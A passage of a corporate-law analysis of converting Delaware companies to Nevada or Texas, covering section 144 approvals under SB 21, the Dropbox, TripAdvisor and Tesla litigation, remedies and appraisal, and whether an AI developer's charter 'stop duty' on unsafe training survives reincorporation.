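Suppose a company's charter requires 75 percent of all votes to amend certain articles, but this requirement does not cover conversions. The company converts to a Nevada corporation by majority vote, and its new charter lets a majority amend any provision. A founder's gain depends on how many votes the founder has.

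| Founder's votes | Share of outside votes needed to amend under the old charter | Share of outside votes needed under the new charter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 64% | About 29% |
| 49% | About 51% | About 2% |
| 55% | About 44% | None |
| 70% | About 17% | None |
| 80% | None | None |

The founder with 55 percent gains the most obvious benefit. Before the move, he needed almost half of the outside votes to change a protected article, and now he needs none. Entire fairness is moderately better supported on these facts. Defendants can argue that the threshold applied to every share alike, that *Williams* allows a change that strengthens control, and that the founder may never propose an amendment. A court would probably deny a motion to dismiss if the founder also controlled the board, but either side could win after discovery.

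The founder with 80 percent could already amend the charter alone, so the move gives him no immediate benefit. The business judgment rule fits that case, unless he expects to fall below 75 percent. If the company plans to issue shares that would reduce his stake to 70 percent, the conversion preserves a power he would otherwise lose, and the facts closely resemble those of *Crane*.

The founder with 30 percent is in an unusual position because the new charter takes away his power to block any amendment by himself. It also makes it easier for him to pass amendments he likes. That mixture would be difficult to call a unique benefit, so the business judgment rule is the likely standard if nothing else about the move favors him.

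The same is true of a widely held company. Lowering the threshold makes it easier for any group that can assemble a majority to change the charter, and no one knows in advance which group that will be. Enhanced scrutiny would become relevant only if the board was responding to a particular group that was using its power to block amendments.

#### A limit on the company's business

A charter can also restrict what the company does, for example by prohibiting a chemical company from making weapons or imposing a stop duty on an AI developer. Such a limit affects governance because it takes a decision away from the board, but it does not give any stockholder a vote, a board seat or a veto.

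The business judgment rule has the best support as the standard for the loss of governance rights. That support is firm as long as nobody has a side interest, because stockholders then share any gain or loss in proportion to their shares. For example, a founder with 55 percent of the votes and 20 percent of the shares receives only 20 percent of any gain.

*Crane* does not help much, because the founder's control is as large as before. His control may be more valuable now that the company has more options, but the same would be true after any step that expands a controlled company's business, such as buying a competitor. Courts are unlikely to treat all such steps as conflicted. *Coster* does not fit either, since removing the limit does not interfere with anyone's vote.

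Some stockholders may have invested because of the limit and care more about it than about returns, so they suffer a loss that the others do not. But whether entire fairness applies depends on what the insiders gain, and a difference between investors' values does not give a founder a non-ratable benefit. The people the limit was meant to protect may not own any shares, in which case they fall outside this analysis.

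The result would change if the founder owned a separate business that would sell parts to the new weapons division, because he would gain something that the other stockholders would not. The plaintiff would still need to connect the conversion to that business.

The charter's drafters can also change the result by requiring a particular investor's consent before the company can relax the limit. The conversion then removes that investor's veto as well as the limit. The veto belongs to one holder, and its loss gives the decision to whoever controls the board. *Crane* therefore offers a credible argument for entire fairness review of the veto's loss, and a stockholder challenging the move should focus on that loss even if the limit is what everyone cares about.

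## Approvals that restore judicial deference

A controlled company that expects entire fairness review can often avoid it by having independent directors or minority stockholders approve the deal. Until 2025, Delaware courts required approval from both. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), which lawyers call *MFW*, a controlling stockholder bought out the minority. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule would apply if the controller made such a deal conditional from the outset on approval by both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the minority stockholders. The committee had to be free to choose its own advisers and refuse the deal, and it had to negotiate with care. The minority had to be informed and free from coercion. Setting both conditions at the outset prevented the controller from later offering a minority vote in exchange for a lower price.

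A single approval only shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff, according to the history in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). The suit usually still survived a motion to dismiss, so defendants gained little. In *Match Group* (2024), the court extended the two-approval rule from buyouts to every transaction that gives a controller a non-ratable benefit.

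The legislature reversed that extension in March 2025. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) rewrote section 144 of the corporation statute so that most controller transactions need only one of the two approvals.

### Who counts as a controller

Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a stockholder can qualify as a controlling stockholder in three ways:

- by holding a majority of the votes
- by having the right to choose a majority of the board
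- by holding at least a third of the votes and having enough managerial authority to be as powerful as a majority holder

Andrew Houston meets the first test because he has 77 percent of the votes at Dropbox. Jeff Green, who ran The Trade Desk and had 49 percent of its votes, would probably meet the third. A founder with 30 percent would normally meet none of the tests, however much influence he had.

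Scholars disagree about what happens to that founder. Kahan and Rock (2025) argue in *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)* that the statute leaves Delaware's case law on other controllers unchanged. If they are right, a founder with 30 percent whom a judge considers a controller under the older cases might still need both approvals. A reply published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) called their claim "jaw-dropping".

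Kahan and Rock's reading seems weaker. Section 144 provides that nobody "shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting its criteria. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) adds that stockholders outside the definition owe no fiduciary duties. Kahan and Rock's reading would also require a founder with 30 percent to obtain more approvals than one with 60 percent.

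If directors of a company without a controller have a personal interest in a transaction, either the disinterested directors or the disinterested stockholders can similarly approve it. If most of the directors are interested, the board must use a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

### The committee route

A controlled company can protect a transaction through a committee if it meets these requirements:

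1. The board appoints at least two directors and determines that each of them is disinterested.
2. The board expressly gives the committee authority to negotiate the transaction, or oversee the negotiations, and to reject it.
3. Every member knows the material facts, including what the controller stands to gain.
4. A majority of the committee's disinterested members approve or recommend the transaction, in good faith and without gross negligence.

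The fourth requirement is less strict than the old law. Under *Match*, one conflicted member could disqualify the whole committee. Now, if a judge finds that one of three members was conflicted, the approval still counts as long as the other two supported it.

At a public company, the court presumes that a director is disinterested if the board decides that the director meets the stock exchange's rules for independence from both the company and the controller. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. A private AI developer would not get the presumption.

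Committee approval suits some benefits better than others. If a conversion removes a minority's board seat, the founder gains but the outside directors may not, in which case they can judge the change independently. If the benefit is protection from lawsuits, however, every director receives it. Section 144 defines a material interest to include "the avoidance of a detriment", which would cover escaping liability. The benefit must also be large enough to impair a director's judgment, and after the TripAdvisor ruling, general protection from future claims probably is not. But directors who already face a serious claim could not safely approve a move that weakens it, so the company would need committee members whom the claim does not threaten.

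### The disinterested-vote route

A company can instead seek approval from its disinterested stockholders. It must make the transaction conditional on their approval by the time it submits the transaction to them. The vote must be informed and uncoerced, and a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders must be in favor.

This vote is easier to satisfy than the one in *MFW* because the condition no longer has to exist from the outset and the statute counts only votes cast. If disinterested stockholders own 100 million shares with one vote each, and holders of 40 million vote, just over 20 million votes in favor are enough. Section 266 still requires a majority of all outstanding votes for the conversion, but the controller's own votes count toward that majority.

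TripAdvisor and its parent would both have failed this test, with minority support of 5.4 percent and 30.4 percent respectively. Even with higher support they would have failed, because neither board had made its reincorporation conditional on a minority vote.

But under the new law, a company in TripAdvisor's position would not need to win that vote. It could appoint a committee that met the statute's requirements and complete the move with the same 5.4 percent support.

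Approval by disinterested stockholders may not protect the stockholder who loses most. Suppose a founder holds 55 percent of an AI developer's votes, investment funds hold 35 percent, and a safety-minded investor holds 10 percent along with a veto over changes to the stop duty. The developer proposes a conversion that would end the veto. If the funds are disinterested and vote yes, the proposal wins 35 of the 45 disinterested votes, or 78 percent, even though the safety-minded investor votes no.

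### When a company needs both approvals

Section 144 still requires both approvals for a "going private" transaction. For public companies, the statute uses a federal definition that broadly covers deals in which insiders end the public market for the shares. For private companies, the term covers transactions in which the disinterested stockholders lose all or substantially all of their shares but the controller does not.

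The definition for private companies lists conversions and domestications, but an ordinary conversion falls outside it because the controller's shares also become shares of the new entity. In the Dropbox case, the Plumbers & Fitters Local 295 Pension Fund accepts that Houston's shares changed along with everyone else's, so the move did not need both approvals. A private developer would need both if its conversion paid investors cash for their shares while the founder kept his.

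### Earlier transactions and the 2026 ruling

SB 21 applies to transactions that took place before it became law, except in lawsuits that were pending or finished on February 17, 2025, and for demands for company records made by that date. The TripAdvisor, Trade Desk and Tesla suits therefore stayed under the old rules. Dropbox's board approved its move in January 2025, but the fund did not sue over the move until April, so the new section 144 applies to that suit. The fund had demanded records four days before the cutoff, so that demand falls under the old rules.

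Thomas Rutledge challenged SB 21 six weeks after the governor signed it. He owned shares in Clearway Energy, formerly called NRG Yield, and alleged that it had overpaid its majority stockholder for an asset connected to a wind project. A committee had approved the purchase at $107 million, and the deal closed at $117 million. Minority stockholders did not vote on it, so the committee's approval could protect the deal under SB 21 but not under *Match*.

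On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected Rutledge's argument that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies. Justice Traynor explained that the Court of Chancery still hears claims for breach of duty and that SB 21 changes only how it reviews them. He pointed out that the legislature had overridden judge-made protections before. In a 2001 case, the court had held that a statute allowing quick mergers with a subsidiary took priority over entire fairness. Rutledge conceded that this precedent probably could not survive if he won.

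The plaintiff also argued that the law destroyed a claim he already had. The justices replied that he could still sue. They thought he had probably lost only an expectation that the old standard of review would continue, and the constitution does not protect such an expectation. Even if he had lost a vested right, they said, the law was reasonably related to a legitimate purpose.

The decision makes the new approvals dependable for transactions that section 144 covers. It does not settle whether a reincorporation is one of them.

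### Whether section 144 covers a reincorporation

A "controlling stockholder transaction" is either a deal between the company and its controller or an act that gives the controller "a financial or other benefit not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally." A typical conversion is not a deal with the controller, so it qualifies only if it gives the controller such a benefit.

The fund argues that Dropbox's move gave Houston extra benefits, including greater protection from liability, the end of entire fairness review, and an exemption from Nevada's restrictions on mergers with large stockholders. The statute's definition of a controlling stockholder transaction helps the fund because, unlike other definitions in the same section, it does not require the benefit to be material. The statute also lists conversions among possible going-private transactions, which shows that legislators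 thought a conversion could be a controlling stockholder transaction, at least when it gives the controller something extra.

The fund then argues that if a covered transaction has neither approval, the defendants must prove that it was fair. On that reading, SB 21 would have undone much of the TripAdvisor ruling, because a controlled company that moved on a clear day without either approval would again face the strict test. A sentence in *Rutledge* supports the fund. After describing the two approvals, the court wrote that without them "liability can be avoided only if" the transaction is fair.

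On the opposing reading, section 144 protects defendants and does not create new grounds for suing them. It lists three ways to make a transaction safe, but does not make every other transaction a breach of duty. A plaintiff would still have to show that entire fairness applies under the case law, and the TripAdvisor ruling requires a material benefit. The synopsis fits this reading because it states that the amendments do not displace "other protections available at common law". A defendant could also argue that a change of law affecting every share is not a special benefit to the controller.

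The second reading seems better. Legislators wrote SB 21 to make transactions with controllers easier to defend, so they probably did not mean to tighten the rule for reincorporations seven weeks after the justices had relaxed it. The sentence in *Rutledge* came from a summary of the statute in a case about its constitutionality, where nobody disputed this point. But the missing word "material" gives plaintiffs a serious argument.

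The Court of Chancery may have to decide how to read section 144 in the Dropbox case. In June 2025, McCormick (2025) paused that suit, *Plumbers & Fitters Local 295 Pension Fund v. Dropbox, Inc.*, until the Delaware Supreme Court had ruled on SB 21. The fund said that the defendants' motion to dismiss would necessarily involve section 144, which the defendants denied. McCormick wrote that she would have to interpret the section to resolve that disagreement.

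### Dropbox's evaluation committee

On October 23, 2024, Dropbox's board appointed a committee of three directors, with a fourth as an ex officio member, to consider reincorporation. The company described this "evaluation committee" as a "working group to study and evaluate" the relevant information and make a recommendation. The committee met six times before the board approved the move.

The fund's best argument is that the committee lacked the power to reject the transaction. Section 144 requires the board to give a committee that power expressly, and the fund alleges that this one could only make recommendations. The evidence comes from Dropbox's account of the committee's role, which the board repeated in its January resolutions. A judge can compare those documents with the statute without deciding what anyone intended.

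The fund also alleges that the committee had no authority to negotiate. Dropbox could respond that a conversion has no other party to negotiate with, but the committee could have bargained with management and Houston over the new charter. For instance, Nevada lets a company's articles impose more liability on directors than its default rules do, and a committee with real power could have demanded that. It could also have opposed Houston's exemption from the merger restrictions.

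Other parts of the fund's case depend more on inference. The fund says the minutes record no discussion of Houston's interest in the move, but Dropbox redacted substantial parts of them. It also says the committee's members wanted protection for their role in the company's change of strategy. Its allegation that there is no sign the committee received the plan of conversion or the Nevada charter matters more, because directors who had not seen the new charter could hardly have known all the material facts about it.

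The committee's design probably reflects the law in October 2024, when SB 21 did not exist and a committee alone would not have restored the business judgment rule. A failure to satisfy section 144 would therefore not show bad faith, but Dropbox would be unable to rely on the committee and would have to defend the move another way, most likely under the TripAdvisor ruling. It could not rely on a stockholder vote, because Houston approved the move alone.

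A committee with the right powers can still fail if its members try to please the founder. In 2026 Vice Chancellor Laster blocked a plan by the internet company Cloudflare to change its share structure and preserve its two co-founders' voting control. He found a reasonable chance that stockholders could prove that a special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. Tian's *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court* (2026) reported that Laster then sent the ruling to the Delaware Supreme Court. A similar dispute over Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares is set for a hearing in January, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. These cases should give boards a better idea of how closely judges will examine a committee's motives when a founder's control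 is at stake.

### Claims that the approvals do not block

Neither approval exempts a company from following its own charter. Section 144 preserves suits that seek a court order because a transaction violated the charter, the bylaws or the corporation statute. If a charter's two-thirds voting clause covers conversions, the company needs that vote even if a committee has validly approved the move.

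The section also leaves judges free to consider injunctions against measures meant to deter a change of control or a change in the board's membership. A stockholder who thinks a conversion is a defensive measure could therefore still ask for enhanced scrutiny and try to block the conversion before it takes effect.

### Separate votes under the federal proxy rules

Public companies must also follow Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14a-4, which covers the proxy card on which stockholders give their voting instructions. The card must list each separate matter and let stockholders vote for or against each one, so that a company cannot attach an unpopular change to a popular one. In 2013 a federal judge blocked a vote at Apple because the company had combined several charter changes in a single proposal.

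A reincorporation can raise the same problem, because stockholders might welcome a move to Nevada but object to a new charter that drops a minority's board seat. If the change is material and the company chose to make it, the rule may require a separate vote on it. A difference that follows automatically from the new state's law is harder to separate from the move itself. SEC staff also let companies combine matters so closely connected that they are effectively one.

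The rule mainly gives outside stockholders information. It does not raise the number of votes a proposal needs, so a founder with a majority can still pass every item. The company can also make the move conditional on all the proposals passing, which largely returns stockholders to an all-or-nothing choice. But separate vote totals would show how many outside stockholders accepted losing a particular right, and a plaintiff could use those figures in court.

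A controller can avoid the rule completely by acting through written consent, because the company then doesn't need to solicit proxies. Dropbox's *Schedule 14C Information* is an information statement, which tells stockholders about a decision without asking for their votes. The fund alleges that Dropbox chose this method partly to prevent ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise institutional investors on how to vote, from opposing the move.

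The rule also does not apply to a private AI developer whose shares are not registered with the SEC. Its investors would get a separate vote on removing a stop duty only if the charter or a contract gave them one.

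## What survives the move and what a court can order

Stockholders who fail to stop a conversion may still have claims about what happened before it. Under Section 266(e) of the Delaware Code, a conversion does not affect "any obligations or liabilities of the corporation incurred prior to such conversion". It also does not remove any personal liability that directors or others had already incurred, or change which state's law applies to matters that arose before the move.

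### What a company has "incurred"

The easiest case is a breach committed before the move. Suppose an AI developer's directors knowingly let a training run continue past the charter's stop condition in May, and the developer becomes a Nevada corporation in June. The directors incurred their liability in May, so Delaware law still governs it and Nevada's more lenient rules do not excuse them. If the claim belongs to the company, it stays with the company, because section 266(h) treats the converted company as the same entity. The pension fund suing Dropbox alleges that the move eliminated Delaware claims that stockholders could bring on the company's behalf. That allegation is hard to reconcile with the statute, although stockholders may find such claims harder to bring after a move.

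A contract with an outsider should survive too. If the developer has promised a government customer that it will halt training after a failed safety test, it took on that obligation when it signed, even if no test has failed yet. Under section 266(h), a company keeps its "debts, liabilities and duties" after it converts, and the customer can enforce them as if the Nevada company had made the promise. The developer cannot remove the promise by adopting a new charter, though the customer could waive it.

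A continuing charter rule probably does not survive the move. A stockholder could argue that a stop duty is literally one of the company's "duties", and that a company should not be able to end it by filing a certificate. But section 266(l) lets the company attach a new governing document to its plan of conversion. If every rule in the old charter also survived as a duty, the company would have two charters, which might conflict. Stockholders can also lawfully change a charter, so including a rule in it does not commit the company to keeping that rule forever.

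The case is harder to decide if the stop condition has already been met. Suppose a model fails its safety test on March 1, the developer keeps training it, and the conversion takes effect on March 10. The developer remains liable for the nine days before the conversion. The stockholder could argue that the obligation to stop training also survives, like a debt that fell due before the move. The developer would answer that the obligation lasted only as long as the charter that created it. The stockholder's argument is more plausible than it would be if the model had not yet failed the test, but a 2026 decision about Tesla makes it harder to win.

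### Which law applies and which court hears the case

A Texas judge can decide a claim governed by Delaware law. The distinction between the governing law and the court that hears the claim was central to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), which concerned derivative suits (those that stockholders bring on the company's behalf).

Tesla announced its planned move to Texas on April 17, 2024. Its bylaws then required derivative suits to go to Delaware courts, but the proposed Texas bylaws would send them to Texas. Stockholders filed three suits in Delaware before the vote on June 13:

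- On May 24, Michael Perry accused Elon Musk of selling Tesla shares on inside information.
- On June 10, Rhode Island's public employee pension system made a similar accusation, and added that Musk had taken a business opportunity from Tesla by founding the AI company xAI.
- On June 13, a group led by the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund accused Musk of diverting Tesla's employees, microchips and data to his other companies.

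Stockholders approved the move and the Texas bylaw a few hours after the third suit was filed. On April 13, 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David enforced the new bylaw and dismissed all three suits without deciding whether the accusations had merit.

The plaintiffs argued that the bylaw in force when they sued should control. David replied that courts sometimes look at later events when deciding where a case belongs. She relied partly on a California case involving the opposite move. A California company had moved to Delaware after a stockholder sued it, and the California court enforced the company's new Delaware forum bylaw.

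The plaintiffs then argued under section 266(e) that Tesla had incurred an obligation to litigate in Delaware. David held that they had never had a vested right to a particular court. Delaware law has long allowed companies to amend their governing documents in ways that reduce stockholders' existing rights, because investors know when they buy shares that those documents can change. Filing a complaint did not secure the right either, since a judge could still dismiss it for being in the wrong court.

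The plaintiffs' other argument under section 266(e) was about choice of law. They said a separate section of the Delaware statute, which stops companies from barring these suits from Delaware's courts, still applied to claims from before the move. David disagreed because that section covers only Delaware corporations, and Tesla was no longer one when it adopted the Texas bylaw. She added that the bylaw regulated where stockholders could sue, not which law applied. Tesla conceded that Delaware law governs the merits of claims about conduct before the move.

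The decision weakens the argument that a stop duty survives a conversion. A forum bylaw is easier to change than an entrenched charter right, but David's reasoning about investors' expectations applies to both if the company changes them lawfully. That reasoning would not help a company that needed a two-thirds vote and never obtained it.

Foley's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”* also shows that a new forum bylaw may apply to suits filed after the company announces its move. Most stockholders learn of a move from the announcement, so they may be unable to sue early enough to be sure of a Delaware court. They would have a better chance of staying in Delaware if their suit had progressed further, since Tesla's defendants accepted that enforcing a late bylaw might be inappropriate once the parties and the court had spent time on a case. David also emphasized that Tesla's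 owners had voted for the Texas bylaw, and that point would matter less if a founder had approved the move alone.

### Blocking the move or paying for it

A stockholder who sues early enough can ask for an injunction, a court order that stops the conversion before it takes effect. The TripAdvisor plaintiffs asked for one in 2023. Laster dismissed that request but let the rest of their case continue. He reasoned that damages would be enough, because a controller could leave Delaware "on fair terms" by compensating stockholders for their lost rights.

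That reasoning fits litigation rights better than a stop duty. Money can compensate an investor whose shares lose value. But paying investors does nothing for the outsiders the duty was meant to protect, and it poorly compensates an investor who bought shares because of the duty. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the harm is irreparable, which is a traditional ground for an injunction. The argument for blocking the move is stronger if the company skipped a vote that its charter required, because it would then lack the authority to convert.

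After the move, damages would depend on how much value the outside stockholders had lost. The judge would have to determine what the missing rights were worth, which is difficult. If the judge valued them at 1 percent of a $20 share, each share would have lost 20 cents, and the owners of 50 million outside shares would have lost $10 million in total.

### Whether share prices can measure the loss

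One method is an event study. An economist estimates how much a share's price would normally have moved on the day of an announcement, given the market's movement, and subtracts that from the actual change. The difference is called the abnormal return. If a share was expected to rise 1 percent but fell 0.5 percent, its abnormal return is −1.5 percent, or a loss of $30 million for a company worth $2 billion.

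In the TripAdvisor appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that courts could use share prices to value one state's corporate law against another's. In practice, share prices also react to everything else investors learn on the same day. For example, the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) first recorded a 37 percent fall at Sonoma Pharmaceuticals as the reaction to a reincorporation proposal. But the company had announced a cheap share offering that day, and it filed the proposal three days later, when its abnormal return was −2.6 percent.

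#### What recent studies found

The SMU researchers studied companies that had proposed moving, mostly to Texas or Nevada.

| Event | Companies | Average abnormal return | Chance of a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 47 | −0.22% | 60% |
| Vote or other outcome | 31 | +0.16% | 82% |

These results are evidence against a large average loss, but they cannot rule out a small one. The researchers estimate their sample could reliably detect only average effects of about 1.1 percent or more, while studies of corporate governance typically find effects of 0.2 to 0.5 percent. A 0.5 percent loss would cost the owners of a $10 billion company $50 million.

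The data also need more checking. The researchers had not yet verified the event dates for 30 of the 49 companies they began with. They report averages of −1.11 percent for moves to Texas and −1.66 percent for moves to Nevada, which do not fit an overall average of −0.22 percent. Those two figures may predate some of the corrections.

Other researchers have studied changes in the law instead of moves. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What Are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy*, examined Nevada's Senate Bill 203, which weakened the principle that directors should put stockholders first. They compared affected Nevada companies with others before and after the change. The affected companies' governance got worse, and they lost more than 4 percent of their value, measured by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. Studying a change in the law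 avoids a problem with studying moves, which is that companies choose when to move and may announce other news at the same time. But the study measures the effect of one Nevada law on companies already there, so a judge could not simply apply the 4 percent figure to a company arriving from Delaware.

*Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a simpler study of Delaware's own 2025 reform, found no such loss. It compared Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with the index's other companies and found that their share prices moved similarly. The study had few controls and acknowledged that investors might have anticipated the reform or might not expect serious misconduct at companies that large. Earlier evidence on moves to Nevada was no clearer. In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (2017), Eldar knew of no event study showing that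 these moves affected share prices, and cited research that had found higher Tobin's q among Nevada companies.

A judge could not determine what one company's stockholders had lost from even a reliable average. TripAdvisor's abnormal return was −0.46 percent when it announced its plan in April 2023, and ordinary daily fluctuations could easily explain a change that small. A private AI developer has no daily share price, so a judge would have to rely on recent funding rounds and competing experts.

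If judges cannot calculate what stockholders lost, damages may not be the adequate remedy that Laster assumed, and a plaintiff could argue for an injunction instead. This argument could help stockholders who can show that losing their veto gave a controller more power. It would not have helped the TripAdvisor plaintiffs, who never reached the question of remedies because they failed to show a material benefit to the insiders.

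### Undoing a completed move

The Plumbers & Fitters Local 295 Pension Fund wants the court to rescind Dropbox's move to Nevada, which would reverse the move and put the parties back where they were. If the court refuses, the fund asks for rescissory damages, which are the financial equivalent of undoing the deal, and compensation for the lost stockholder rights. It also asks the court to take back the insiders' improper benefits as far as Nevada law allows.

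Full rescission seems unlikely. Dropbox had been a Nevada corporation for 21 months by early December 2026, and investors had bought and sold its shares throughout that time. A Delaware judge could not amend Nevada's corporate register, and would probably have to order the defendants to take the steps needed to return the company to Delaware.

Restoring one lost right would be more practical. A judge could order the directors to propose an amendment adding a veto or a stop duty to the Nevada charter, and order a controlling founder to vote for it. The company could stay in Nevada, and the judge would not have to put a price on the clause. This remedy would work best when one person has enough votes to pass the amendment, as Andrew Houston does at Dropbox. It would come too late if the developer had already trained or released the model that the duty was meant to stop.

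### Appraisal

Appraisal, the right to be paid the judge's valuation of one's shares in cash, does not require proof that anyone did wrong. The procedure appears in the State of Delaware's *Section 262 of the Delaware General Corporation Law*, and a stockholder can easily lose the right by missing a step:

1. The stockholder must keep the shares until the conversion takes effect and must not vote for it or consent to it.
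2. The stockholder must send the company a written demand before the vote. Voting no does not count as a demand. If a founder approves the move by written consent, the deadline is 20 days after the company sends notice of appraisal rights.
3. Someone entitled to appraisal, or the company, must file a petition within 120 days after the conversion takes effect.

The market-out exception removes appraisal rights for shares that trade on a national exchange or have more than 2,000 holders of record. Those rights return if the company makes stockholders accept anything other than shares in a corporation, apart from cash for fractional shares. Stockholders of a listed company that became a Nevada corporation would have no appraisal rights, but they generally would if it became a limited liability company, unless the new interests were shares. Investors in the Nevada corporation could sell their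 shares, but selling would not recover their loss if the move had already lowered the market price.

Appraisal could seriously deter a private AI developer from converting. If the developer were worth $8 billion and holders of 10 percent of its stock demanded appraisal, it might have to pay them $800 million in cash. The judge must ignore any value that comes from the conversion itself, so these investors would not share in profits the developer expected to make by escaping its stop duty. Appraisal also would not restore that duty.

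A company can also grant appraisal rights in its charter for both conversions and charter amendments. Investors who want to entrench a stop duty could use these rights to make removing it expensive, whether the developer amends its Delaware charter or reincorporates elsewhere without the duty.

### When the new state changes its rules

Stockholders can lose more rights after the move, when a Delaware court can no longer review the change. Tesla's stockholders approved the move to Texas in June 2024. According to a stockholder proposal on the investor network PRI's page *Amend the Bylaws To Repeal 3% Derivative Suit Ownership Threshold*, they had been assured that their rights in the two states were "substantially equivalent" and that they had no reason to expect substantially weaker litigation rights in Texas.

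Eleven months later, on May 14, 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) took effect. It allowed the minimum shareholding for derivative suits that Christine Hurt criticized, and the next day Tesla's board adopted a bylaw setting the highest minimum allowed, 3 percent. The bylaw applies to anyone who wants to "institute or maintain" a derivative suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Moves to Stymie Shareholder Lawsuits After Musk Pay Saga* (2025). Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares, far below 3 percent, when he brought the Delaware suit over Musk's pay.

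The proposal on PRI's page identified only four holders that appeared to own enough stock to bring these suits: Musk and the fund managers Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street. Hurt's count on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is lower, but by either count almost every Tesla stockholder lost the right to sue in this way.

The same Texas law restricts stockholders' access to company records in connection with a derivative suit they have brought or expect to bring. They keep their right to obtain evidence once a suit is under way, but they must first find enough to file one.

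Attempts to reverse the threshold have failed so far. Tesla's investors rejected proposals to limit the company's use of the new Texas laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. One proposal would have required a two-thirds stockholder vote before the company could restrict who may submit stockholder resolutions. The legal blog post *Derivative Suits* (2026) reported that a district court upheld the ownership-threshold statute in another stockholder challenge.

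The threshold could also affect the three suits that David sent to Texas. None of the plaintiffs is among the four large holders on PRI's page. They could argue that section 266(e) preserves Delaware's rules on who may sue over conduct before the move, and those rules set no minimum shareholding. Tesla could answer that the threshold is a procedural rule and leaves Musk's liability unchanged. David did not address this question. If Tesla is right, a liability can survive a conversion even though almost nobody can enforce it.

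Hurt explains that any corporation with more than 500 stockholders, even a private one, can adopt a threshold under Texas law. That could include a large AI developer. If the developer were worth $100 billion and set the threshold at 3 percent, a stockholder would need to own $3 billion of its shares to sue on its behalf.

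## Who can enforce a stop duty and what a public benefit corporation's directors owe

A stockholder who owns enough shares to sue over the loss of a stop duty must still persuade the court to apply a strict standard of review. That is difficult if escaping the duty raises the value of every share by the same percentage.

### The shared-benefit problem

The defendants could argue as follows:

1. A stop duty is expensive, because the developer may have to halt a profitable model.
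2. Removing the duty therefore makes the developer more valuable.
3. Every share has the same claim on that value, so the founder and the outside investors gain proportionally.
4. A proportional gain does not trigger entire fairness, so the business judgment rule applies.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and investors expect the duty to cost it $5 billion. A founder with 20 percent of the shares gains $1 billion when the duty ends, and the other stockholders gain $4 billion. The founder may well be reincorporating for that $1 billion, but the other stockholders gain the same amount per share.

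Disputing the second premise does not help the plaintiff much. The stop duty might attract cautious customers, so removing it could make the company less valuable. But every share would then lose value, and the founder would still have gained no unique benefit.

A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of other companies has a conflict of interest with a founder who has most of his wealth in the developer, because an unsafe model could damage those other companies. The fund might object on that ground, but its loss would come from its other investments, and a court would probably look only at what insiders and other stockholders receive from the transaction itself.

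The third premise is the vulnerable one, because a plaintiff can defeat it by identifying a benefit the insiders get other than through the value of their ordinary shares.

#### Special voting stock

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with a share designed to keep its seven co-founders in control. This single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters and has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). At the $83 offering price Anthropic (2026) announced, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion.

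If a company with this structure escaped a costly restriction, the founders' ordinary shares would rise in value with everyone else's, and their special share would still carry 50.1 percent of the vote. Special voting stock therefore does not create a unique benefit by itself.

It could do so if the new charter also strengthened the special share. Anthropic's Class F share disappears once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. A new charter without that condition would prolong the founders' control, much as the new shares in *Crane* let NRG keep a majority it was about to lose.

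#### Pay, suppliers and old claims

A cash bonus is a simpler example. Suppose the developer will pay its founder, and no other stockholder, $200 million when it releases a model that the stop duty currently blocks. The plaintiff would still have to show that the bonus is material, which is easy if the founder is otherwise worth $50 million and much harder if he owns $20 billion of stock.

A stockholder that sells computing power to the developer could gain from both a higher share price and more sales. Amazon and Google own Anthropic stock. The prospectus describes the holders of their class as mainly strategic business partners, but that class generally has no votes. A supplier's extra sales would matter only if the supplier controlled the developer, or if directors with ties to the supplier helped approve the move.

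Directors who have already ignored the duty could also gain from a conversion. Their liability would survive an ordinary conversion, but the new state's rules might leave almost nobody able to enforce it. In that case, a plaintiff could cite *Riverstone* and *Harris* to argue for strict review.

### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Investors might hope that a developer's legal form would solve the shared-benefit problem. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a specific public benefit in their charters. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance three interests:

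- the financial interests of stockholders
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the charter

The public benefit stated in Anthropic's charter is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." The directors can therefore choose safety even if that lowers the share price. But the statute does not specify how much weight they must give safety, and the stated benefit includes no condition under which Anthropic must stop.

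#### The safe harbor

Section 365(b) protects directors from most disputes about how they balanced competing interests. A director satisfies his duties if the decision was informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

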